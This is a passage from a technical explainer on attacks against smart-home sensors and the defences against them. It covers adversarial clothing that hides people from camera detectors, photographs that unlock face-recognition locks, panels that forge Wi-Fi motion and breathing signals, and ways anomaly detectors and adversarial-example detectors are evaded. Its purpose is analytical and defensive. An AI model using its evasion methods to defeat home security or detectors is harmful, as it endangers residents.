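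In the equation for the room, the attacker's sound and the resident's voice add up to a single recording $r$ before any software receives it. The software would have to separate the two sounds before it could label the source of each. An audio language model that accepts both a spoken request and a recording to analyse has a further problem, because either one may contain speech that sounds like an instruction.

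*Piggybacking on Perception* gives two reasons why recognising the owner's voice isn't a sufficient defence. Many assistants serve several people or temporary users, so registering every voice is impractical, and attackers can imitate a registered voice. An assistant that obeyed only registered voices would also ignore guests and might not recognise a resident with a bad cold.

Even perfect voice recognition would not have stopped the notification attack, because it was the owner who said "yes" to a question the assistant had asked. The system had no way to determine which of its two questions the owner had understood.

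## Changing what cameras and motion sensors observe

An attacker can also change what is in front of the sensor without tampering with the sensor, the data path or the software. A visitor might wear a printed pattern that stops a doorbell camera from recognising a person, or hold a photograph of the owner up to a face-recognition lock. Someone who can get into a room can install a panel that makes a Wi-Fi motion sensor detect a moving person who isn't there.

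### How a printed pattern hides a person

Many home cameras alert the owner only when a model finds a person in the picture, which avoids alerts about cats and moving branches. The model, an object detector, proposes many rectangular boxes and gives each one a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. Software discards the boxes below a confidence threshold, often about 0.5. Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same person, so the software keeps only the most confident of any that overlap heavily. If no "person" box passes the threshold, the owner gets no alert.

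The attacker computes a pattern that lowers this confidence, prints it and wears it. The altered photographs described earlier had slight changes to every pixel, but here the attacker can completely change only a small part of the image. Anyone watching the video still sees a person, perhaps with an odd pattern on their chest, so this is an adversarial example rather than a forged reading.

In its basic form, the attacker looks for the pattern $p$ that gives the lowest average confidence over many pictures:

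$$\min_p \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} C\big(x_k \oplus T_k(p)\big)$$

Each $x_k$ is a picture of a person, $T_k$ is a simulated change in the pattern's size, angle and lighting, and $C$ is the detector's confidence that the picture contains a person. The symbol $\oplus$ means pasting the pattern onto the picture. Attackers who play sounds through a loudspeaker average over simulated rooms for the same reason.

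If the attacker defines $C$ as the average confidence of the boxes covering a person, $C$ can be low while one box still triggers an alert. Boxes lowered to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, for example, average only 0.33, but the third triggers an alert. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a term that averages only the boxes above a set confidence, so the search concentrates on those most likely to remain as detections. Two further terms move the boxes off the person and disrupt the step that removes overlapping boxes. Yan and colleagues argue that attacks on one part of a detector often fail because the other parts compensate. They had surveillance and self-driving cars in mind, and a car needs to know exactly where a pedestrian is. Position matters much less for a doorbell, which still sends an alert if the box is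 slightly off the person.

The method dates from 2019, when Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé published *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. Their pattern was on a piece of cardboard that a person held in front of the body. Later researchers put patterns on T-shirts and simulated how fabric stretches and wrinkles. A cardboard square or a shirt front works only while it faces the camera, so researchers next covered the whole body. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes how to compute a repeating pattern, print it on cloth and sew clothes from it. Any part of the cloth that the camera sees then contains some of the pattern.

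### Angle, distance and light

A pattern that works as an image file can fail once someone prints and wears it. If a camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a 90-degree view, a pattern 20 cm across is 96 pixels wide at 2 metres and 24 pixels wide at 8 metres. If the software shrinks the picture to a third of its width before passing it to the detector, those widths fall to 32 and 8 pixels. Detail too fine for the remaining pixels to show is lost, so a pattern that depends on it stops working as the wearer moves away. Turning 60 degrees away from the camera also halves the pattern's width in the picture.

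Printers can't reproduce every colour, and cameras adjust their brightness to the scene. To account for this, Yan and colleagues add a term that keeps the pattern's average brightness near the middle of the range and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. This limits the patterns an attacker can use but makes them easier to print.

In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) simulated these conditions more fully. They built the pattern from small tiles that look like ordinary camouflage and rendered it in a 3D scene with varying viewpoints, distances, lighting and backgrounds. They then made the clothing and tested it at several distances and angles. The natural appearance matters on a doorstep because a neighbour might remember a visitor in a garish shirt.

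*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a test of a pattern printed on A4 paper and worn on a person's chest, with a blank sheet as the control. The researchers filmed the person with an iPhone from an approaching car. With the blank sheet, the small open detector YOLOv4-tiny found the person with a confidence above 0.9. With the printed pattern, it missed the person for more than two consecutive seconds once the car was within 4 metres. The pattern caused the failure, since the blank sheet covered just as much of the body. The car must have averaged less than 2 metres a second over that stretch, which is not much faster than a visitor walking up to a front door. But a doorbell has a different lens and probably runs a different model.

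### Infrared cameras at night

A clothing pattern designed for daylight may not show up on camera at night. Many surveillance cameras switch at night to near-infrared light, which people can't see, and illuminate the scene with small lamps around the lens. Dyed fabrics reflect this light in much the same way whatever their colour, so the camera records most clothing as pale and plain.

*Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (Niu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses tape on clothing. Retro-reflective tape returns light towards its source. Because the camera's infrared lamps are next to its lens, this tape looks bright to the camera from almost any angle, while black plastic tape looks dark. The attacker can therefore combine the two to make large bright and dark patterns that the detector has rarely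 or never seen in training. Retro-reflective tape looks bright in infrared even when it is black, so the pattern can be hard for a passer-by to notice.

To find a pattern, Niu and colleagues divided a computer model of the human body into 31 parts, each either bright or dark. They kept five parts dark, including the head and hands, because tape is hard to attach there. The other 26 parts allow about 67 million combinations. A program tried some of these on simulated figures in front of real night-time backgrounds, kept those that most lowered the YOLO-based detector's confidence, and recombined them. The search didn't need the detector's parameters. The researchers then taped a pattern onto real clothes and found that it could also fool the detector.

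Blocks the size of an upper arm should survive distance and blur better than a finely printed pattern. Attacking a product would still be harder than the result suggests, because the search needs the detector's confidence after each attempt, and a doorbell's app usually shows only whether it sent an alert. The attacker would probably need a transfer attack, as *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) assumes for surveillance cameras. That study showed its pattern on a flat screen to make the tests repeatable, so it didn't test how the pattern works on a creased shirt.

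Niu and colleagues used a research camera, and the driving study used a phone. Both ran detectors that anyone can download, so neither result gives a success rate for a commercial doorbell. A home camera may also have a separate motion sensor that responds to body heat, which a printed pattern would not affect. A camera set to record continuously will still record even if a pattern suppresses the alert.

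### Photographs, screens and masks

Evidence from actual products is much stronger for face-recognition locks. These locks turn the camera's picture of a face into a list of numbers and open if it is similar enough to the list stored when the owner registered. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) defines a presentation attack as presenting a false biometric sample to the sensor. The sample can be a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask, and the attacker can often get the owner's picture from social media.

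A photograph of the owner is a forged reading. The recognition model correctly identifies the owner's face and is wrong only about whether the owner is present, which it was never trained to judge. With the printed spectacle frames mentioned earlier, the attacker's own face is in front of the camera, and the pattern on the frames makes the model misidentify it. Specialists often call both "presentation attacks". *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists masks and such glasses as tools for presentation attacks, but excludes radio interference with the camera itself from the term.

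A more accurate recognition model should help against the glasses, but it can make a photograph more effective. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) reviews several studies in which face-recognition systems accepted more than 90% of printed and on-screen faces, with a few exceptions. The clearest exception also rejected many genuine users. The review concludes that systems which recognise real faces better seem more prone to these attacks. To stop a photograph, the lock needs a separate check that the face is live or three-dimensional.

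In spring 2026, consumer associations in Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei published tests of 30 smart-lock models. Testers opened three face-recognition locks with photographs, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's incident-database entry *Smart Locks' Facial Recognition Vulnerabilities Exposed in China* (2026). The summary doesn't give the number of models with face recognition, so their failure rate can't be calculated from it. In one test described in SAYS's *Some Smart Locks In China Can Be Unlocked Using Just A Photo*, one researcher registered a face and another opened the lock with a photo of it. The testers also opened 12 of the 30 models with copied keycards. Copying a keycard may therefore be easier for a burglar than fooling the camera, though it requires getting close to the card.

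An engineer involved in the tests blamed manufacturers for lowering the recognition threshold so that doors open faster. That would explain a different kind of failure better. In August 2025, a Xiaomi lock in Beijing reportedly opened for a man delivering food, whose face the owner said resembled his own (Mothership's *Xiaomi smart lock in China wrongly identifies deliveryman as homeowner, unlocks door* (2025)). Nobody attacked the lock. It simply matched the wrong face, and a stricter threshold might have prevented that. A sharp photograph of the owner can match the stored face better than any lookalike does, so raising the same threshold may not keep it out. (The engineer may have meant the threshold of a separate check for live faces, in which case the explanation fits.)

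The same confusion can make a product's specifications look more reassuring than they are. Philips' *人脸识别智能门锁* (2023), a data sheet for a face-recognition lock, gives a false recognition rate of at most 0.0001%. Such a rate normally describes how often the lock accepts a stranger's real face, not a picture of the owner. The lock's protection against pictures comes from its pair of cameras, which capture the face in three dimensions and, according to Philips, can distinguish it from photographs and video. A flat photograph can reproduce everything a single ordinary camera records about a face at one moment, but it has the wrong depth, so whether it works as a forgery depends on whether the lock measures depth.

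Consumer groups have tested many more phones than locks, so the phone results give a better idea of how common the weakness is. Which? used a printed photo to fool 133 (64%) of the 208 phones it had tested since October 2022. The yearly rate rose from 53% in 2023 to 72% in 2024 and fell to 63% in 2025. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports a similar result from a consumer association, in which 92 of 133 models still on sale failed. According to Which?, most Android phones use two-dimensional face recognition. These percentages don't apply to locks, but a cheap lock with a single camera has the same difficulty with depth.

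Masks add the depth that a photograph lacks. Earlier studies found face recognition highly vulnerable to them. In a more recent test cited in the 2026 review, though, two commercial systems rejected custom silicone masks of eight people at a strict setting that accepted only 0.01% of wrong faces. A custom mask also takes far more effort to make than a printout of a picture from social media.

*Ghost Attack* (2026) describes a new way to present a false face, adapted from a nineteenth-century optical illusion, and lists indoor security systems among the likely targets. The researchers photographed faces on a laptop screen, not live people, and tested software models set to accept 1% or 5% of wrong faces. Those rates are at least 10,000 times the one on the Philips data sheet, so the high match rates in the paper are weak evidence that the attack would fool a lock with a strict threshold.

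China's market regulator warned about face-recognition locks in 2018 and advised people to turn the feature off and use an alternative, such as a fingerprint with a password (Biometric Update's *Chinese government warns about vulnerability of residential facial recognition smart door locks*). Even so, 41.5% of the smart locks sold on China's traditional e-commerce sites in the first quarter of 2026 had face recognition, according to market data in DoNews' *2026年智能锁十大品牌排行榜与人脸识别选购指南*.

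### How Wi-Fi reveals movement

Wi-Fi signals travel from a router to another device along many paths, some direct and others bouncing off walls, furniture and people. The receiver measures the combined result, called the channel, for every packet of data to correct for the distortion. Wi-Fi sensing uses the same measurements to detect what is moving in the room. Home security products that work this way are already on sale, and a 2025 Wi-Fi standard supports sensing directly.

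The radio waves in the experiments described here are about 5.4 cm long. If a reflected path becomes longer by $\Delta L$, the wave on it arrives later in its cycle by

$$\Delta\phi = 360^\circ \times \frac{\Delta L}{5.4\text{ cm}}$$

When a person's chest rises by half a centimetre, the wave's path to the chest and back can shorten by about 1 cm, which shifts the reflected wave's phase by 67 degrees. The reflected wave then combines differently with the other waves, making the total signal slightly stronger or weaker. If the person breathes regularly, this change repeats with every breath, so software can count the breaths. Walking changes the paths much faster and produces a different pattern.

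### A panel that imitates a person

A programmable reflector, or metasurface, can produce the same changes without anyone in the room. The one that Kortz and colleagues used is a circuit board slightly larger than a sheet of A4 paper, with 256 small reflecting elements. Each element has two states, and switching it reverses the wave it reflects. The receiver then measures

$$H = H_{\text{static}} + H_{\text{event}} + \sum_{l=1}^{256} \pm H_l$$

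where $H_{\text{static}}$ comes from the direct path and the walls, $H_{\text{event}}$ from anyone moving, and $H_l$ from element $l$. The attacker chooses the plus and minus signs.

Elements with only two states can together imitate a gradual movement. Suppose three elements contribute 3, 2 and 1 units, each with a plus or minus sign. Their sum can be −6, −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 or 6. By switching the signs at the right moments, the attacker can make the sum rise and fall as it would if a chest were moving. With 256 elements the steps are much finer, but there are about 10<sup>77</sup> combinations, far too many to try. Kortz and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict the channel for any combination and used its gradients to search for suitable ones. The gradients come from the attacker's own model of the room, so the attacker doesn't need to know what software the victim runs.

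The attacker first records a real event, such as someone walking, then finds a combination of signs for each moment of the recording and plays the sequence back. The earlier RISiren attack switched between only two combinations. It reproduced the feature many systems use to recognise movement, but it made the raw channel jump up and down in a way no moving person would. The newer forgery followed the recording in both the feature and the raw channel.

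### Five attackers and what they achieved

To train the network, the attacker has to learn how the panel affects a receiver they don't control. Kortz and colleagues tested five ways to do this.

| Attacker | How they learn the panel's effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest partner | Controls the device that transmits to the victim and measures the channel from that end | Close copies of walking, clapping and sitting down in a laboratory |
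| Feedback eavesdropper | Reads channel reports that Wi-Fi devices send unencrypted | Three breathing estimators deceived |
| Replica builder | Rebuilds the victim's setup in another room | 34% of imitated activities classified as intended |
| Owner of a hidden antenna | Puts an antenna where it mirrors the position of the victim's antenna | 58% classified as intended |
| Environment cloner | Visits once and measures how an object reflects radio waves | Reflections of three metallic objects imitated |

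The dishonest partner came closest to a perfect forgery. When the panel had to match one antenna pair at one frequency, the error was about 0.02% of the signal's energy, compared with 0.008% between repeated measurements of an unchanged room. Each combination of signs has to match everything the receiver measures at a given moment, so forgery is harder with more antennas and a wider band. With 16 antenna pairs and the full band, a forged clap had an error of about 0.2%, which did not meet the researchers' criterion for success. They note that two real claps differ by more than that, so a classifier might still accept the forgery.

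For the breathing test, the attacker recorded a person taking 10 breaths a minute and replayed the recording through the panel. Three published estimators gave 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths a minute for the forgery, and 10.5, 10.0 and 10.2 for the genuine recording. The researchers hadn't designed the attack for any of these methods, which supports their claim that it doesn't depend on the software. They report results for only one breathing rate, though. If the attack works as reliably in a bedroom, a monitor for an elderly resident could report calm breathing when nobody is there.

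The activity tests used two inexpensive Wi-Fi devices and a classifier for clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving. It recognised 92% of genuine recordings. It classified 58% of the hidden antenna's forgeries as the intended activity, compared with 20% by chance. Scrambling the order of the samples in each forgery lowered the rate to 19%, so the classifier was responding to the imitated movement. Errors in the forgeries looked like fast motion, which hid slow activities such as sitting down and made the classifier predict walking or clapping too often.

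These forgeries were less accurate than the laboratory copies, with an average error across the whole band of about 3.5% of the signal's energy. They scored 58%, compared with 91% for the attacker's own genuine recordings at the hidden antenna, and the gap reflects the errors in the forgeries.

The replica's 34% is less certain because it varied by 13 percentage points between rounds of testing, about as much as its lead over the scrambled version. Most of the loss occurred before the panel was involved, because the classifier recognised only 47% of the attacker's genuine movements in the replica room. However, an attacker who wants to set off a motion alarm may not need to forge a particular activity, and a forged wave that the system mistakes for walking would be enough.

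### What the attacker needs in the room

In all five cases, the attacker has to place the panel on site. The panel has to be near the Wi-Fi devices because its reflection weakens with distance, although a larger panel could be farther away. The need for physical access excludes most strangers but not a guest, a landlord or a member of the household.

The room must not change between the time the attacker learns the panel's effect and the end of the attack. If somebody moves a chair, the prepared combinations no longer work. The dishonest partner and the eavesdropper can keep measuring and update the combinations, but the replica builder can't detect the change. Nobody can move in the room during the attack, because the receiver would record the real person along with the forged one.

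The experiments therefore show how to make an empty room seem occupied, but not how to hide an intruder. Kortz and colleagues cite other work on bypassing intrusion detection. Their attack is more useful for causing false alarms until the owner turns the system off, or for making an absent person seem to be at home. A housemate can do either more easily by walking through the room.

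## How software tries to tell manipulated input from genuine input

The simplest defence is a range check, which rejects any value outside fixed limits. For Squid, a limit at the tariff's 35p cap would reject false prices above 35p but accept a false price of 33p.

A range check does limit the damage. It raises the lowest target that a false price can make Squid set from the valve's minimum of 7 °C to 13.5 °C on the default line. The household's own settings would give the same target on an expensive evening, when the price is genuinely 35p.

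Software can also limit how fast a value may change, since a living room doesn't warm by ten degrees in a minute. An attacker can get round this by changing the false reading slowly. *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2025) mentions industrial attacks that alter a control system gradually and set off no alarm until the system fails.

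Other rules concern the order of events. *A Personalised Formal Verification Framework for Monitoring Activities of Daily Living* (2025) based such a rule on the floor plan of one older person's home. If the bedroom sensor detects motion and the bathroom sensor detects it later, the corridor sensor must detect motion in between. The rule was meant to check that the sensors worked, but it would also expose a forged bathroom reading unless the attacker forged a corridor reading too.

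### Learning what is normal in a household

Nobody can write a rule for every habit, so some systems learn them from data. An anomaly detector flags input that departs from a learned or specified pattern of normal behaviour. *SHATTER* (Haque, Ngouen and colleagues, 2023) studies one that protects a heating and cooling system. The heating and cooling system tracks who is in which room and what they are doing, because a person cooking needs more cool air than a person reading.

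For each resident and room, the detector checks the arrival time and length of each stay. A resident might enter the bathroom at 2 p.m. and shower for 20 to 30 minutes, or enter the bedroom at 10 p.m. and sleep for six to eight hours. Plotted on a graph, these pairs form clusters, and the detector raises an alarm when a new pair falls outside all of them.

Haque and colleagues drew a polygon around each cluster, so that a schedule of room visits would raise no alarm if it satisfied a set of inequalities. They gave these inequalities to a solver and had it find the false schedule that would cost the household the most while staying inside the polygons. Solving for a whole day at once would take too long, so the program worked through it ten minutes at a time. On one recorded evening, one resident was in the living room and the other was out. The false schedule put both in the living room and,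 after six minutes, moved one to the kitchen, where ventilating for an active person costs about 20 times as much.

The data came from ARAS, a public dataset that records the activities of two residents in each of two homes, minute by minute, for a month. The researchers tried two common clustering methods, DBSCAN and k-means. DBSCAN leaves unusual points out of its clusters, while k-means assigns every point to a cluster.

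| Attack | House A, cost per month | House B, cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the anomaly detector | $775.83 | $518.50 |
| Stays within the k-means clusters | $745.04 | $454.61 |
| Stays within the DBSCAN clusters | $549.58 | $299.69 |

The detectors flagged 60% to 100% of the false readings in the first attack, so they stopped a careless attacker. But the attack that avoided the stricter detector still more than doubled House A's normal monthly cost of $244.69. That detector removed about 43% of the extra cost.

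When the researchers tested the detectors on attacks that made no attempt to evade them, k-means scored better than the other method for three of the four residents. It did much worse against an attack designed to evade detection, because its clusters had stretched to include outlying points and so accepted a wider range of manipulated input. The first test couldn't reveal this weakness because its attacks fell far from the clusters' edges. A high detection rate against known attacks can therefore be a poor guide to which detector to buy.

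The attacker in this study has considerable advantages, including full knowledge of the detector and the ability to read and alter the measurements. With only half of the detector's training data, the attacker raised House A's cost under DBSCAN to $461.01. In another version of the attack, the attacker also used inaudible voice commands to switch on appliances that matched the false activities, which added $124.93 a month in House A. That addition fell to $33.74 when the attacker had access to the sensors in only two of the four zones.

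The researchers also built a 1/24 scale model of the house, using light bulbs to represent people and appliances. Altering the model's messages for an hour's worth of data raised energy use by 78%. This confirms that the false messages have a physical effect, but a month of data from two homes is little evidence of how tight a detector could become after a year.

In later work, Meskini and colleagues assumed a less informed attacker, who has the training data but doesn't know the detector's design. The attacker trains a substitute detector and uses it to alter abnormal records until they look normal, keeping each value within its valid range. The researchers tested six detectors on records from electric-car charging stations and on readings from a room-monitoring testbed. On the charging data, CatBoost, a widely used detector, caught 92.1% of abnormal records before the attack, 83.5% after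 small changes and 50.8% after the largest ones. On the room data, performance declined the most under attack for the detectors that did best on clean data.

### Checking one device against the others

*Physical Event Verification in Smart Homes* (Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes Peeves, a system that uses an event's physical side effects to test whether it really happened. When a door opens, for example, it trips its contact switch, but it also lets in light, changes the air pressure and shakes the wall. Peeves learns the pattern that each type of event leaves in the surrounding sensors and looks for that pattern whenever a device reports the event.

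Researchers installed 48 sensors in an office that four people used as normal for two weeks, and recorded 2,773 events of 22 types. For each sensor, the software found the seconds in which an event showed up most clearly and compared those readings with the ones just before. Some of the links between events and sensors were unexpected. The pressure sensor inside the fridge responded when the office door closed, and every power meter registered a voltage spike when someone switched the light on or off.

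The researchers could make the system stricter or more lenient, and the table shows both settings for some of the events. At the lenient setting, the system accepts every genuine event. At the strict setting, it catches 99.9% of false reports sent at random times.

| Event | Genuine events in the test | False reports caught at the lenient setting | Genuine events rejected at the strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
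| Door opened | 179 | 100% | 0% |
| Light switched on | 25 | 99.98% | 0% |
| Radiator switched on | 19 | 98.93% | 5.3% |
| Window opened | 24 | 0.35% | 4.2% |
| Window closed | 24 | 17.63% | 33.3% |
| Doorbell used | 27 | 0.36% | 55.6% |
| Radiator switched off | 21 | 7.65% | 100% |

Nine of the 22 event types had no errors. Results were good for door events because many kinds of sensor respond to them, and for light switches because a few sensors respond very reliably. Switching off a radiator had the worst results, close to chance. No sensor gave a distinctive signal for it, presumably because a radiator cools slowly and silently.

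One event explains the seemingly contradictory figures for opening a window. The strict setting rejected one of 24 genuine openings. To accept that one too, the system had to be so lenient that it accepted nearly every false report. Birnbach and colleagues suggest that such outliers occur when somebody does something familiar in an unusual way, such as opening a window by an inch.

The perfect scores also come from small samples. The test included only 20 uses of the coffee machine, and a system that wrongly rejects 14% of uses in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of accepting all 20. For the 179 door openings, a system that wrongly rejects 1.7% would have the same chance of a perfect score.

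An attacker who can read all the sensors may do better by waiting for the right moment. With the system set to catch 99% of randomly timed false reports, this attacker could get a false "fridge closed" report accepted 56% of the time, after a typical wait of about eight minutes. Waiting helped much less for most other events, because the signals that reveal them come after the event, too late for the attacker to use.

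*Evasion Attacks and Defenses on Smart Home Physical Event Verification* (Ozmen, Song and colleagues, 2023) identifies a more serious weakness, which is that many different events leave similar traces. Turning on the television raises the light sensor's reading, so a genuine measurement supports an attacker's false report of "light on" at that moment. If a rule in the home unlocks the patio door when the light goes on, the false report unlocks it. Two events can also cancel each other out. If an oven warms the room while an air conditioner cools it, the temperature sensor may show nothing unusual, and an attacker can suppress the report that the oven is on.

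An attacker can do this just by watching the home's traffic and choosing the moment, without tampering with a sensor. Ozmen and colleagues tested Peeves and a similar system, HAWatcher, in a studio flat and a patient room with 16 sensors in total. They judged that 67% of the event patterns Peeves had learned, and 75% of HAWatcher's, were open to this kind of evasion. Adding rules about combinations of events prevented 40% of the attacks on Peeves and 64% of those on HAWatcher. Moving two sensors in each room prevented the rest, but few households will rearrange their sensors according to a formal analysis.

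A home camera can replace many small sensors. *Seeing Is Believing* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that compares successive pictures of each device to check whether a reported change happened. In a week-long test at two sites with 21 devices, the system caught 99.24% of false reports at one site and 97.23% at the other, with no more than two false alarms a day at either. It can only confirm visible changes, such as a lamp turning on or a door opening, so it can't confirm that a room has cooled by three degrees.

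All these results assume that the attacker hasn't compromised the sensors used for checking. *Haunted house* (2022), which extends the Peeves experiment, drops that assumption. It finds that a single classifier fed by every sensor is vulnerable to false data from compromised ones, and proposes a more secure way to combine the sensors. It also shows that, for 11 of the 22 events, most suppressed reports can be detected without false alarms. No method of combining sensors helps if the attacker controls enough of them, and Ozmen and colleagues concede that someone who can forge every event and reading will pass any such check.

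One signal may also reach several sensors at once. A radio wave from the next flat might make two thermometers of the same model agree on the same wrong temperature. Xiao and colleagues examined whether feedback control, learned perception or combining sensors can stop out-of-band signals, and concluded that none of them can stop the signals completely.

### Detectors for adversarial examples

A doorbell camera can't use a second device to check whether a visitor's shirt carries an adversarial pattern. Researchers have therefore tried to detect altered input by examining only the input itself, for example by training a second neural network to tell altered images from ordinary ones.

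In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of the many detectors proposed by then. They distinguished three attackers: one who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows how it works but not its parameters, and one who knows both. The last two are adaptive attackers, meaning they know the defence and design the input to pass it.

Against the ignorant attacker, some detectors looked excellent. One second-network design caught 98% of altered handwritten digits. To defeat it, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single function. If the classifier gives each of $N$ labels a score $Z_F(x)_i$, and the detector gives a score $Z_D(x)$ that is positive for suspicious input, the merged function has one extra label, "altered":

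$$G(x)_i = Z_F(x)_i \;\; (i \le N), \qquad G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x)+1)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

The extra label has the highest score when the detector's score is positive, and one of the ordinary labels does when it is negative. The attacker can run a standard attack on $G$ and aim for an ordinary label that is wrong, which fools both networks at once. This worked every time. The changes to the digits had an average size of 2.31, compared with 2.05 when there was no detector, so the defence barely made the attack harder.

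All ten detectors failed against the fully informed attacker. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as digits. The attacker without the detector's parameters could train a copy of the detector, develop an attack against the copy, and use it on the original. Someone who has read about a product's defence but can't extract its software is in roughly the same position.

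These experiments left open whether someone would eventually build a good detector. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that this problem is closely tied to building a robust classifier, which researchers already knew to be hard. A detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ for an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects it. One can turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$.

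The construction is short. Suppose the classifier receives an altered image $\hat{x}$ that lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. It searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ until it finds one that the detector accepts, and outputs that image's label. The search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Any image $x'$ that the search finds satisfies

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

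so the detector, having accepted it, must have labelled it correctly. Error-correcting codes work on the same principle: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search would take impossibly long for a real neural network, so it isn't a practical way to build a better classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a detector is 90% robust to changes of 8/255 per pixel, a classifier with 90% robustness at 4/255 must be possible, but the best known figure on the same images was about 79%. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any that had been built, though none of the detectors' inventors had claimed such a breakthrough. The proof doesn't rule out that one of these claims was right, but that would be surprising, because the evidence Tramèr cites suggests that classifiers'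 robustness is limited by a lack of data rather than computing time, and the construction needs no extra data.

Detectors have a similar record on sensor readings. Meskini and colleagues tried several existing detectors of adversarial examples on their charging and room data, but the detectors failed when their designers couldn't assume a particular model or attack. Training with a small set of slightly altered examples improved detection considerably and took little computation. Given Carlini and Wagner's results, the first question is whether this improvement would hold against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

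Tramèr's theorem concerns small changes to a genuine input, so it doesn't apply to a forged price or a replayed breathing signal, which aren't made that way. It also doesn't limit a defence that uses information from outside the image.

### Pixels that never see light

One recent defence gets information of that kind from inside the camera. Many image sensors have a few columns of pixels under an opaque cover, which the camera uses to measure its own electronic noise and subtract it from the picture. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use these pixels to detect radio interference. Interference that gets into the camera's wiring disturbs both covered and uncovered pixels, but nothing in front of the lens can change the covered ones.

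With no attack, the covered pixels had values around 16 and never above 100, while under attack the highest value in an image averaged about 680. A simple threshold on how much the covered pixels vary separated the two cases. When the researchers set the threshold so that the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were equal, both were 2.7% for their main sensor and between 0.9% and 4.2% across the four sensors they tried. The check takes about a seventh of a millisecond per image on a small, cheap computer.

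In the tests, the antenna was only 5 to 20 cm from the sensor, and at 20 cm the interference no longer visibly affected the picture or the covered pixels. Manufacturers rarely give outsiders access to the real covered pixels, so the researchers imitated them by masking ordinary ones. They varied the frequency, power, angle and duration of a plain sine wave, but didn't design a signal to avoid affecting the covered pixels. Their assumed attacker could do so in principle, and early detectors of adversarial examples failed against attacks designed to evade them.

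Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to escape detection in every one of the 30 images a camera takes each second, and put the chance at 0.027<sup>30</sup>, which is practically zero. That calculation assumes the errors are independent, which they probably aren't, since an interfering signal too weak to be detected in one image is likely to be missed in the next. False alarms could cluster for the same reason, for example while a faulty appliance runs nearby. At 30 images a second, a 2.7% error rate would flag about 70,000 genuine images a day, so a product would have to combine many images before raising an alarm.

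Software cannot use the covered pixels to detect an adversarial shirt or a photograph of the owner's face, because the sensor records ordinary light correctly in both cases.

### Why a perfect forgery passes every check of this kind

A model can't separate two events that reach it as the same numbers, and neither can a check that looks only at those numbers. The same holds for a whole collection of forgeries that vary just as genuine measurements do:

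$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{forged}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{genuine})$$

If forged readings are indistinguishable from genuine ones, a check that rejects 99% of the forgeries will also reject 99% of the genuine readings. The two rates can differ only to the extent that the forgeries differ from genuine readings.

Replayed data can differ very little from genuine input. Software that stores old readings could detect that this Tuesday's motion data exactly matches last Tuesday's, which hardly ever happens naturally. The attacker can prevent an exact match by adding a little random noise to each value.

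Checking a sensor against other independent sources, such as a camera's view of the door or a covered pixel, helps because controlling several sources is harder than controlling one. But if an attacker can forge all the readings consistently, the software still cannot tell them from genuine input, because it has only those readings to compare.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a detector checks a heating system's input every half hour, or 17,520 times a year, and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine readings. Each home then gets about 17.5 false alarms a year, or one every three weeks.

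Now suppose that one home in 10,000 suffers one manipulated reading a year and that the detector never misses one. Across 10,000 homes there would be about 175,200 false alarms and one real one. A resident who receives an alarm should put the chance of an attack at

$$\frac{1}{175{,}200 + 1} \approx 0.0006\%$$

For at least half of its alarms to be real, the detector could raise only one false alarm in about 175 million checks. No detector in the studies above comes near that rate. Fu and colleagues reported up to two false alarms a day, which would mean up to 730 a year in a single home.

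The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on who lives in the home. If a hostile former partner alters one reading a month, the same detector produces 12 real alarms and 17.5 false ones a year, so about 41% are real. The detector could therefore be quite useful to someone with a reason to suspect interference, even though it is useless as a standard feature.

Waiting for several flagged readings in a row seems like an easy way to reduce false alarms. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once every six years across all 10,000 homes. The software would miss an attack on a single reading but catch one that lasted five hours, like the attack on Squid.

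In practice, innocent causes of alarms tend to persist. Birnbach and colleagues came across two in their own office: a window shade that acknowledged its commands while it was stuck, and a radiator valve that didn't register that a blocked pin had left it heating constantly. If one home in 100 had a fault like that each year, the three-in-a-row rule would still produce 100 false alarms for every attack on one of the 10,000 homes. (The owner would presumably like to hear about the fault, but not as a report of an intruder.)

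Sensors also drift as they age, so a thermometer may read half a degree high after a few years. Meskini and colleagues excluded one family of detectors from their tests partly because those detectors compare new input with the training data and may flag such harmless changes.

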